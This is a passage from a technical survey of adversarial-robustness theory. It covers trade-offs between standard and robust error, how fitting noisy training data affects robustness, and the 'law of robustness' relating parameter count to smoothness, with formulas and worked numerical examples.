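Under ℓ2 attacks, there is no trade-off between standard and robust error if the classes are equally common. But Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that when one class is more common, no classifier minimises both. More data, more computation or a different type of model can't remove this trade-off.

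An example with a single input shows why. Suppose the input has a mean of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with noise of variance 1, and 80% of examples are positive. The most accurate classifier predicts "positive" when the input is above −0.69. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 effectively moves the means to +0.5 and −0.5. The classes then overlap more, so the input is weaker evidence and the classifier should rely more on positives being common. Moving the boundary to −1.39 minimises the robust error, lowering it from 20.8% to 18.6%, but raises the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7%.

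With three classes, the best robust classifier can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data. Without an attack, the most accurate classifier assigns an interval to the middle class. Under attack, both edges of that interval are vulnerable, so a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error. A tiny change in the problem can determine which of the two classifiers is better.

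Unequal noise can also create a conflict between standard and robust accuracy when the classes are balanced. Suppose one input has a mean of 1 times the label and noise of standard deviation 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 times the label and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The second input is much more informative, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. But an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.3 can cancel that mean. The most accurate classifier relies heavily on the second input and has a standard error of 0.08% and a robust error of 37.7%. The most robust classifier relies more on the first input and has a standard error of 4.5% and a robust error of 18.0%.

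### Directions that can be defended at no cost

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a block feature model to study such differences between inputs. The model divides the inputs into groups, each with its own variance, importance in the true rule, and exposure to attack. The labels follow a linear rule with noise. The attacker's budget is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so it can allow larger changes in some directions than in others. The engineer chooses a separate ellipsoid for the attacks used in training.

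The robust error is the sum of the standard error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but incorrectly with one. A system of scalar equations again gives the exact errors.

If there is only one group, the training budget stops mattering as data accumulate. Tanner and colleagues proved that the standard and robust errors at any training budget differ from those at zero budget by at most a constant divided by n/d. This extends the ℓ2 finding for Gaussian clouds to labels from a noisy linear rule. It also shows that single-group data are too simple to represent problems where adversarial training still makes a difference when data are abundant.

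With two groups, the choice of what to defend has a lasting effect. In one experiment, both groups were equally useful for predicting the label, but an attack damaged one more than the other. Putting more of the training budget on the fragile group reduced the boundary error but increased the standard error, so their sum, the robust error, could rise or fall. Defending both groups uniformly worked well, because the same perturbation does more damage to inputs with little variance, so training already protects them more. Tanner and colleagues also found that uniform defence worked well on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, as did a defence that gave more protection to directions of low variance.

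The conflict disappears when the attacker's strongest directions are unrelated to the label. The true rule gives those directions no weight, but noise in the sample may lead a trained model to give them some. Adversarial training can remove that weight without discarding useful information. In experiments with abundant data, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, so the robust error equalled the standard error. When the attack was strongest along the true rule, the robust error was lowest at one particular training budget, which an engineer would have to find by cross-validation (repeated training and testing on held-out data).

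The free defence requires some knowledge of the attacker, since the training attacks in these experiments had the same shape as the test attacks. It also doesn't protect against ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, which can change the informative directions as easily as the irrelevant ones.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

An attack along the true rule can also change the correct label, which the usual robust error doesn't take into account. Vilucchio and colleagues calculated how much error remains when only their "consistent" attacks count, which leave the true score unchanged. For a linear rule, this restricts the perturbation to directions perpendicular to the true weights. Such a perturbation can move the model's score only through the part of its weights that points away from the true direction. Under ℓ2 attacks and labels without noise, the restriction is equivalent to a smaller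 test budget:

ε_test √(1 − cosine²).

The more closely the model matches the true rule, the less the restricted attacker can do. The errors below are for Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and a test budget of 0.5.

| Cosine with the true rule | Standard error | Robust error, true score unchanged | Usual robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |

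The two measures nearly agree for the poor classifier in the first row, but the restriction removes all of the usual robust error for the perfect one. In Vilucchio and colleagues' calculations, both errors decreased with more data, and the restricted one decreased faster. The restricted error never reaches zero at a finite n/d, because the true weights in their model can take continuous values, so even the best possible estimate of them is slightly misaligned.

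The restricted measure is probably too lenient, because it excludes attacks that change the true score without changing its sign, which also preserve the label. The error from all label-preserving attacks therefore lies between the two figures in each row. Nobody has a formula for the true score of a photograph, so deciding which perturbations to count requires judging what the picture still shows.

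The best training budget can depend on how robust error is measured. For two Gaussian clouds, unlimited data and ℓ∞ attacks with a test budget of 0.5, the usual robust error is lowest at a training budget of 0.5. The restricted robust error, which counts only attacks that leave the true score unchanged, is lowest with ordinary training, where the budget is zero. Ordinary training points the weights along the class mean, so these attacks can't affect its predictions, and its restricted error equals its standard error of 15.9%, the lowest possible. Training with a budget of 0.5 raises the standard error to 17.0%, and the restricted error can't be lower than that. Under ℓ2 attacks, both robust errors are lowest when the cosine between the weights and the class mean is largest, so the best training budget is the same for both.

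## Whether fitting the training data exactly harms robustness

A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually interpolate, meaning it fits every label exactly. If the labels are noisy, it also fits the noise, which could plausibly make it less robust. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) found that interpolation can harm robustness even when every label is correct.

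### Harm without noise

Their regression problem has independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and labels that follow a linear rule θ* exactly. They compared two models, neither adversarially trained. One is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The other is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖₂² to the average squared error and therefore doesn't fit the labels exactly. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 and may use only consistent attacks, which leave the true output unchanged.

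Ridge regression had a lower robust risk than the interpolator, even with many more dimensions than examples. It didn't lower the standard risk, which is lowest for the interpolator when there is no noise. Donhauser and colleagues proved an exact formula for both risks in the proportional limit, and experiments with 1,000 examples matched it closely.

The formula is easiest to understand by splitting the trained weights into a part along θ*, of size v, and a perpendicular part of length b. If θ* has length 1, then

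standard risk R = (1 − v)² + b²,

robust risk = R + 2√(2/π) ε b √R + ε² b².

As in classification, a consistent attack works only through the perpendicular part, so that part both adds ordinary error and helps the attacker. A shortfall in v does not help the attacker. A ridge penalty shrinks both parts, but it shrinks the perpendicular part faster. With four dimensions per example, the formula gives the following values.

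| Model | v | b² | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under attack, the interpolator performs slightly worse than a model that ignores its inputs. The best ridge model has a robust risk 6% lower than the interpolator's, but it captures only half as much of the true rule, so the improvement comes mostly from making smaller predictions.

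The harm arises here because training selects the shortest interpolator, which is far from θ*. Fitting the labels exactly can't alone explain the harm, since θ* also fits every label and has zero robust risk under consistent attacks.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in classification, this time with adversarial training. They trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.1, on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, with labels given by the sign of the first input. Once the ridge penalty was weak enough for the model to classify every attacked training example correctly, weakening it further substantially raised the error on new data. Stopping gradient descent early helped much as a penalty did.

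Label noise does not seem to explain the result. An unrestricted attack of this size does introduce some, because it moves about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, but training with consistent attacks, which never cross the boundary, gave nearly the same robust error.

Their explanation for classification is a conjecture supported by simulations. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so training mainly raises the average margin, whereas with a weak penalty it raises the smallest margin. Since 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, raising the margins of all the worst examples takes many small additional weights. These increase the ℓ1 norm, which makes an ℓ∞ attack more powerful. The true rule uses a single coordinate and has a large average margin, but its smallest margin is tiny because some examples lie close to the boundary.

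This would also explain the odd finding that the unpenalised classifier's robust error fell when the researchers flipped enough training labels to make the data inseparable. The error fell because the classifier could no longer maximise the smallest margin. The researchers don't recommend flipping labels as a defence, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

### The budget below which adversarial training interpolates

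In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved that when there are more dimensions than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, every budget up to a certain threshold gives exactly the minimum-norm interpolator, where the norm is the dual of the attack's norm. Donhauser and colleagues left adversarial training out of their regression analysis because, they wrote, the usual ℓ2 version prevents a regression model from interpolating, but this is true only for large enough budgets.

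The threshold depends on how much each label contributes to the length of the weights. Let N be the dual norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. By the duality theory of convex optimisation, N is also the largest possible value of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ over all numbers α₁, …, αₙ for which ‖Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ‖_p is at most 1. Write α̂ for the numbers that reach this maximum, and A for the largest of their absolute values. The threshold is

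ε̄ = 1/(nA).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove the theorem by checking when the derivative of the training loss can be zero at the interpolator. A more elementary argument shows why small budgets have no effect. Take any weights θ, with errors rᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ on the training examples. By Hölder's inequality,

N = Σᵢ α̂ᵢyᵢ = ⟨Σᵢ α̂ᵢxᵢ, θ⟩ + Σᵢ α̂ᵢrᵢ ≤ ‖θ‖_q + A Σᵢ |rᵢ|.

Shortening the weights by c therefore requires an average absolute error of at least c/(nA), or ε̄c. It also lowers the attack term ε‖θ‖_q by εc. If ε is at most ε̄, this reduction is no larger than the added error, so the average of |rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖_q is at least εN. The training loss is the average of the squares of these numbers, which is at least the square of their average, ε²N². The interpolator has exactly this loss, so no other weights have a lower one. Above ε̄, the derivative condition fails and some other weights have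 a lower loss.

Suppose two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), both have label 1, and attacks are bounded in ℓ2 norm. The shortest weights that fit both labels are (1, 0.5, 0), with length √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The best α is about (0.89, 0.22), so the threshold is 1/(2 × 0.89) ≈ 0.56. Adversarial training returns (1, 0.5, 0) for every budget up to this threshold.

At a budget of 0.7, the solution is about (0.75, 0.5, 0). The model still fits the second example exactly but predicts 0.75 for the first. It stops fitting the first example exactly at a smaller budget because that example's input is shorter, so fitting its label takes twice as much weight.

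Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that the best weights become all zero once the budget reaches ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖_p / Σᵢ |yᵢ|. In the example, this threshold is √5/2, or about 1.12. The model therefore changes with the budget only between about 0.56 and 1.12.

That range disappears if all the inputs are perpendicular and equally long and every label is +1 or −1, because both thresholds then equal the length of an input divided by √n. As the budget passes this value, the model jumps from a perfect fit to predicting zero. In an experiment with 60 examples and 200 Gaussian inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. Ridge regression, by contrast, approaches the interpolator gradually and reaches it only when the penalty vanishes. The squared error is flat near a perfect fit, so even a tiny penalty produces a small error, but the attack adds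 a term proportional to |r|, which has a corner at zero.

An engineer who trains such a model with a small budget may therefore spend extra computation on adversarial training for no benefit. Under ℓ2 attacks, every budget below the threshold gives the same model as ordinary gradient descent on the squared error started from zero, which fits all the label noise. The engineer can compute the threshold from the training data before choosing a budget.

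The threshold can be large enough to matter. For 500 perpendicular inputs of length √2,000, the typical length of a vector with 2,000 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, it is 2.0 if the labels are all ±1. With Gaussian labels it falls to about 0.6, because the largest of 500 labels is about three times the typical size. The threshold is much lower near the double-descent peak, where the interpolator's weights are very large. This fits the finding by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani that adversarial training sharply reduces the peak.

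The theorem also has a more encouraging reading, since the minimum-norm interpolator is as robust on its training data as adversarial training at budget ε̄ could make it. Ribeiro and colleagues derived a bound for new data:

√(robust risk) − √(standard risk) ≤ (ε_test/ε̄) · √(training loss at budget ε̄).

A high threshold does not by itself guarantee robustness. The interpolator's training loss at budget ε̄ is (ε̄N)², so the right-hand side is ε_test·N. The guarantee therefore weakens as the norm of the weights grows, and label noise can make that norm very large.

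### Benign overfitting and label noise

Bartlett and colleagues used the term "benign overfitting" for cases in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in linear regression such a model can still be vulnerable to attacks. As the number of examples grows, the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk goes to zero, but its robust risk goes to infinity at any fixed ℓ2 budget. They measure both risks against the true rule's noiseless output on the original input. The true rule remains robust because its weights have finite length.

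Benign overfitting in regression needs a few input directions that vary a lot and a very large number that hardly vary. Suppose the label is one input of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1. The data contain 1,000 examples, and each example also has 100,000 irrelevant inputs, each with variance 0.0001.

Each example's irrelevant inputs form a vector with a squared length of about 10, and these vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the model can fit the noise in one example by adding a multiple of that example's vector to its weights, with little effect on the other examples. Fitting all 1,000 noise values this way gives the irrelevant weights a squared length of about 1,000/10 = 100. On a new input, these weights add only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the standard risk, because the irrelevant inputs vary little. But an attacker can move the input in the direction of the weight vector,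 which has a length of 10, so a budget of 0.1 shifts the prediction by 1.

| Model | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 0.01 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.011 | 1.19 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

The condition that makes overfitting benign also makes the model vulnerable. The irrelevant inputs have total variance T, which is 10 here. Interpolation shrinks the useful weight as much as a ridge penalty of T/n would, so the model is accurate only if T/n goes to zero. The squared length of the irrelevant weights is the noise variance divided by T/n, so it goes to infinity as T/n goes to zero, unless the noise variance falls at least as fast.

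Without noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so it can't be longer than they are. Hao and Zhang conclude that a noiseless interpolator is always robust, in the sense that its bounded weights keep the robust risk from exploding. This doesn't contradict Donhauser and colleagues, who ask whether another model does better. Their noiseless interpolator also isn't a case of benign overfitting, because its standard risk stays high.

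In the example above, a ridge penalty removes nearly all the damage without reducing accuracy, because the variance of the useful input differs widely from that of the others. Hao and Zhang proved that this isn't always possible. If the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise is moderate, then for every ridge penalty either the robust risk goes to infinity or the ratio of the standard risk to the interpolator's does. In the second case, the standard risk may still go to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's. They also extended the first result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training.

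### A lower bound for every interpolating estimator

Hao and Zhang's result is about one particular interpolator. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, showed that for a broad class of problems, no interpolator of any kind, including any neural network, is both accurate and robust. In these problems, the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, where d stays fixed as n grows, and the label is a smooth function of the input plus Gaussian noise.

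Without the requirement to interpolate, the best possible robust risk over all functions of smoothness β is of order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term is unavoidable because the true function changes over the inputs the attacker can reach. The second is the usual error of learning from n noisy examples.

Now require the model to come within a tolerance t of every training label. Write ξᵢ for the noise in label i. Peng and Yang proved that the best possible robust risk then has a third term:

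average over x of E[ max over training inputs within ε of x of ((|ξᵢ| − t)₊)² ].

The proof of the lower bound needs only the case where the true function is zero everywhere. The labels are then pure noise, so the model's output at training input i has absolute value at least |ξᵢ| − t. An attacker who can reach several training inputs from x moves to the one where the output is largest in absolute value. For the matching upper bound, Peng and Yang start from a good smooth estimate and change it only at the training inputs, or in tiny neighbourhoods around them.

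This construction also explains why interpolation can be harmless without an attack. A random test input almost never lands on one of these narrow spikes, so they barely affect the standard risk, but an attacker can move an input onto one.

With an exact fit (t = 0), the damage depends on nε^d, which is roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach. When this number is small, the third term is about nε^d, the probability that a spike lies within reach. Once the number reaches about 1, the robust risk no longer goes to zero. When it is much larger, the risk grows like log(nε^d), as does the largest of that many squared Gaussian noise values.

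The third term can be calculated for inputs spread evenly over a square, noise of variance 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Ignoring the edges of the square, its values are:

| Training examples | Average number within reach | Third term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 10.2 |

More data makes an interpolating model worse because it puts more noise values within the attacker's reach, and the attacker needs only the largest. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". A model that averages out the noise improves with more data. Min, Chen and Karbasi had also found that more data can hurt, but in their case this was because the linear classifier learned to ignore useful inputs.

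Letting the model miss the labels slightly doesn't help much. The tolerance has to be of order √(log n) before the third term becomes negligible for every budget. This is the size of the largest noise value in the sample, so such a model hardly fits the noise.

Peng and Yang's simulations with a single input agreed with the theory. They compared local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, with a version that uses a special weighting to fit every label exactly. With 80 examples of a cubic function, the two methods had similar standard risks of 0.072 and 0.093, but an attack of size 0.05 raised the risks to 0.158 and 0.827. For another function and an attack of size 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the smoothing method's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact-fitting version's from 1.233 to 2.246.

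They also trained an ordinary neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted the training data more closely, its standard error rose by 14%, while its robust error at a budget of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. This agrees with the theory's prediction, but the result comes from a single small dataset. Long training also changes the network in ways other than how closely it fits the data, so the experiment can't show that interpolation alone is responsible.

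### Networks that fit perturbed data and stay robust

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They constructed ReLU networks that fit noisy labels even when an attacker perturbs the training inputs, and that still have close to the lowest possible robust error. If the underlying function is smooth enough, these networks need only a constant factor more parameters than there are training examples.

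For classification, the network copies a good classifier almost everywhere. Inside a box that extends ε in every direction around each training input, it outputs the training label instead. An attack on a training input stays inside that input's box, so the training hinge loss is zero, even for examples with wrong labels.

A new input is at risk if the attacker can move it into one of these boxes, which is possible when it lies within 2ε of a training input in every coordinate. Such inputs occupy n larger boxes with sides of length 4ε, which together have a volume of at most n(4ε)^d. The robust error exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times this volume. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for every network of this size that minimises the adversarial training loss. Without an attack, only the smaller boxes with sides of 2ε matter, so the bound on the extra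 standard error is smaller by a factor of about 2^d.

Up to constants, this is the same quantity as Peng and Yang's nε^d. Both measure how much of the input space lies within the attacker's reach of a wrongly fitted example, so the theorems give similar estimates of how much interpolation harms robustness, but they cover different budgets. Shi and colleagues require ε to be less than one sixth of the distance between the two closest training inputs. If 100 inputs are scattered at random over the unit square, the closest pair is typically about 0.007 apart, so the budget must be below about 0.0012. The boxes then cover at most 0.2% of the square. With 10,000 inputs, the budget must be about 100 times smaller. Peng and Yang's robust risk stops converging at much larger budgets, where an attacker can usually reach at least one training input.

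The construction also assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that one label is clearly more probable than the other at every input. Shi and colleagues note that classes in CIFAR-10 are about 0.21 apart, far more than the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The theorem allows label noise, but it proves only that good networks exist. The construction uses knowledge of the true distribution, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find such a network.

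The robustness of these networks also doesn't contradict Hao and Zhang. A network can fit a wrong label inside one small box and leave its output unchanged everywhere else. A linear model can't, because any weight it adds to fit one noisy label changes its output on every input. An attacker can therefore use that weight even far from the mislabelled example.

In classification, even a linear model can fit wrong labels and stay robust. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that adversarial training can fit every noisy label on a mixture of two classes and still reach nearly the lowest possible standard and robust errors. The theorem holds when few labels are wrong, the budget is below the margin of the training data, and the number of dimensions is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants,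 10,000 dimensions would allow only about 50 examples. The class means must also grow with the dimension, to a length between about 10 and 100 in this case, while the ℓ2 budget stays bounded.

Under these conditions all the inputs vary, so their total variance T is much larger than n, and small weights are enough to fit the noise. Such a large T/n would also shrink the useful weights towards zero, which ruins a regression model's predictions but not a classifier's labels.

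### What dimension does to the lower bounds

For images, bounds that depend on nε^d are far too weak to explain why interpolating networks are vulnerable. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so at a budget of 8/255, n(4ε)^d is below 10^(−2,000). The real chance of a test image being near a mislabelled training image is higher, because the theory assumes that images fill the cube of possible pixel values evenly and photographs don't. But these theorems don't show that the chance is high enough to explain the vulnerability.

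Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that, with enough data, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels has a robust error of at least one quarter. This holds for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The number of examples needed is roughly the number of balls needed to cover the data, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, divided by the share of flipped labels. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, they estimate that this would be more than 10^784 images.

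A better proof can't reduce that number without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal showed that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels with a robust error that goes to zero as d grows. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 21,000 examples. The examples are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a small region that an attacker rarely reaches.

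In experiments with 50,000 MNIST images, however, robust error rose quickly with the share of flipped labels. The trained networks therefore can't have confined the wrong labels to regions as small as the theory allows. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some ways of fitting the data over others.

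## Whether more parameters help or harm robustness

Most neural networks have many more parameters than they need to fit every training label. Linear models can't be used to test whether the extra parameters help against attacks, because each added weight comes with an added input coordinate. Two lines of theory vary the number of parameters, N, separately from the input dimension, d, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, a model needs very many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. In the other, adversarially trained models often become less robust as parameters are added.

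### The law of robustness

A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in its output to the ℓ2 distance between the inputs. If the constant is 10, moving an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 1. For a linear model, the constant equals the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for models that fit noise. Their inputs typically have length about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and suppose a model's average squared training error is at most σ² − γ, which is possible only if it fits some of the noise. Then, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms,

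Lipschitz constant ≥ (γ/σ) √(nd/N).

The bound holds for every model in the class at once, regardless of the training method. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit requires about nd parameters.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples in 200 dimensions with coin-flip labels of ±1, so that σ = 1 and an exact fit has γ = 1. A model with 100,000 parameters then has a Lipschitz constant of at least order 10. With 10 million parameters, this lower bound drops to order 1. Adding more parameters can't reduce the required constant much further, because random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, so fitting two with opposite labels already requires a constant of about 1.41.

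A linear model has N = d, so its bound is √n however many dimensions it has. If n inputs of length 1 are all perpendicular, the shortest weight vector that fits labels of ±1 is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This sum has length √n, so the bound is of the right order.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L,

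P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant, equal to 1 for Gaussian inputs of variance 1/d.

Suppose we choose one function before drawing the data, and the labels are coin flips between −1 and +1. The function's average must be at least 1 away from one of these labels. The chance that the function outputs that label at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. Roughly half the examples have that label, so the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With M such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most M times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless log M is at least about nd/L².

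A network can represent infinitely many functions, but a tiny change in its weights barely changes the output, so a finite grid of weight settings comes close to all of them. If each of N weights can take 1,000 values, the grid has M = 1,000^N points, and log M is about 6.9N. Since log M must be at least nd/L², L must be at least of order √(nd/N). The argument needs a limit on the size of the weights, because no finite grid covers an unlimited range.

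The constants that the bound leaves out are large. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives explicit values without trying to optimise them. In the example with 100,000 parameters, his theorem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.01, far below the 1.41 that two points with opposite labels already force. The law is therefore useful for showing how the requirement scales with n and d, but engineers can't use it to decide how many parameters a model needs.

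The scaling can't be improved much, because about nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke centre a smooth bump on each training input, with the label as its height, and let it fall to zero before it reaches any other training input. Storing the centres and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. A smaller model can store compressed versions of the centres, but these lie closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, with a steepness that grows as √(nd/N).

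### What a smooth fit is worth

The bump model fits all its training data smoothly but is useless for prediction. In high dimensions, a new input almost always lies outside every bump, so the model outputs zero.

Isoperimetry limits how much any smooth model's output can vary across most inputs. With Gaussian inputs in 200 dimensions and a Lipschitz constant of 2, at most 0.4% of new inputs get an output more than 0.5 away from the average. The output can vary more if the data form separate clusters, such as one per class, because the model's average can then differ between clusters. The law of robustness also covers such mixtures if there are not too many clusters.

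The law therefore gives a necessary condition for fitting noise smoothly, but it does not show that fitting noise is desirable. Smoothness alone does not require many parameters, since a constant function is perfectly smooth and needs only one. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the requirement. There may also be no requirement when the labels have no noise, because a small model could match the true function. Peng and Yang showed that, for inputs of fixed dimension, interpolation harms robustness however large the model is.

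The Lipschitz constant also differs from robust error. It depends on where the function is steepest, even if there are no data there, while robust error averages over typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are related.

They nevertheless compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, though they called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images probably vary in far fewer independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, then nd, the number of images times that dimension, is between about 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The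 MNIST figures are weak support, since the assumed dimension spans a factor of ten and the networks faced ℓ∞ attacks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The law still applies when a large network is compressed. If most weights are zero, the bound depends on the number of non-zero weights instead of N, up to a logarithmic factor. Training a small network to imitate a large one can improve the bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

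### Extensions since 2021

Deep networks need the limit on the size of the weights for the law of robustness to hold, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks with huge weights that violate it. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that two-layer networks need no such limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, showing that with m units the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor.

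Shmalo's proof considers the functions a network can represent rather than its weights. Each ReLU unit creates a kink, a flat boundary where the slope of the output jumps. A function with Lipschitz constant L has slopes between −L and L in any direction, so no jump can exceed 2L. Huge weights must therefore cancel each other, and the same function can be rewritten with bounded weights. The argument doesn't work for smooth units, which have no kinks.

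The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. For any distribution within a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/N), which a model with only n parameters could satisfy with a bounded Lipschitz constant. A second bound, of order n^(1/d), doesn't depend on N. With 10,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 100 in two dimensions but only 1.1 in 100 dimensions. In few dimensions, examples with different labels lie close together, however many parameters the model has.

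Peter showed that a weaker form of isoperimetry preserves the factor of d, as long as the number of parameters isn't too large relative to n. He also proved versions for dependent examples that are successive states of a random process, and for models with K outputs, where the bound weakens by at most √K. When the data form clusters with different values of c, the average c replaces the worst one.

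*The Price of Robustness* (2026) again finds that classifiers need on the order of nd parameters. A classifier that fits its training data with fewer must either have a steep score function or predict with little confidence. Das and colleagues extended the law to a family of losses that, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), covers the common classification losses.

### When enough parameters are not enough

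None of these results shows that a large trained model will be smooth. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) examines two kinds of model that gradient descent fits exactly to the training data, without adversarial training. It measures sensitivity, defined as the length of a new input times the slope of the model's output at that input. If sensitivity stays bounded, moving an input by a small fraction of its length has a limited effect on the output.

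The first was the random-features model, whose first layer is random and frozen. When the labels are noisy and there are many more parameters than examples or dimensions, the model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples. Adding more parameters doesn't change this bound, because the number of parameters cancels out of it.

The second was a neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a two-layer network by assuming that its first-layer weights barely move from their random starting values. If the units respond equally to z and −z, the model's sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/N), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the law, so about nd parameters are enough in this model.

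The result for random features requires the unit's response to have a non-zero average slope over Gaussian inputs. Responses that meet this condition, such as tanh, have a linear part. The square z² has none, because its slopes for positive and negative z cancel. As units were added in experiments with 1,000 input dimensions, the sensitivity of both models levelled off with tanh but kept falling with z². There was a similar difference on images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

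The positive result covers only a narrow range of problems. The number of units can be at most of order d, the number of dimensions, but must exceed the number of examples by more than a logarithmic factor for the model to be robust. There must therefore be fewer examples than dimensions, which isn't true of CIFAR-10. The result also requires units that respond equally to z and −z, and ReLU units don't.

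### Random features under adversarial training

Bombari and colleagues didn't analyse adversarial training, which Hassani and Javanmard had done for random features a year earlier. In their problem, the label is ⟨x, β⟩ plus noise of variance τ², the true weights β have length 1, and each input coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1. The model's output is

f(x) = Σ θ_ℓ σ(⟨w_ℓ, x⟩),

where the N directions w_ℓ are random unit vectors, training adjusts only the weights θ_ℓ, and σ is a ReLU shifted down by 0.40 so that its average is zero. Attacks have the same ℓ2 budget ε in training and testing, and the loss is squared error.

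ReLU units normally prevent an exact formula for the worst attack, because the attack can switch them on or off. Here the directions w_ℓ are spread over so many dimensions that an attack of length ε moves the typical unit's input only by about ε/√d. Very few units are close enough to zero to switch, and their effect vanishes in the proportional limit. The model is therefore nearly linear around each input, and the length S of its local slope is nearly the same at every input.

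The next step is to replace the units with Gaussian ones. Each unit's response splits into a linear part, z/2, and a curved remainder that is uncorrelated with z. Hassani and Javanmard proved that replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30 doesn't change the limiting robust risk. This gives a linear model with Gaussian features, and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces its training to a problem in five scalar variables.

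The risk then takes a familiar form. Write v = ½ Σ θ_ℓ w_ℓ for the linear part of the trained model. In the limit,

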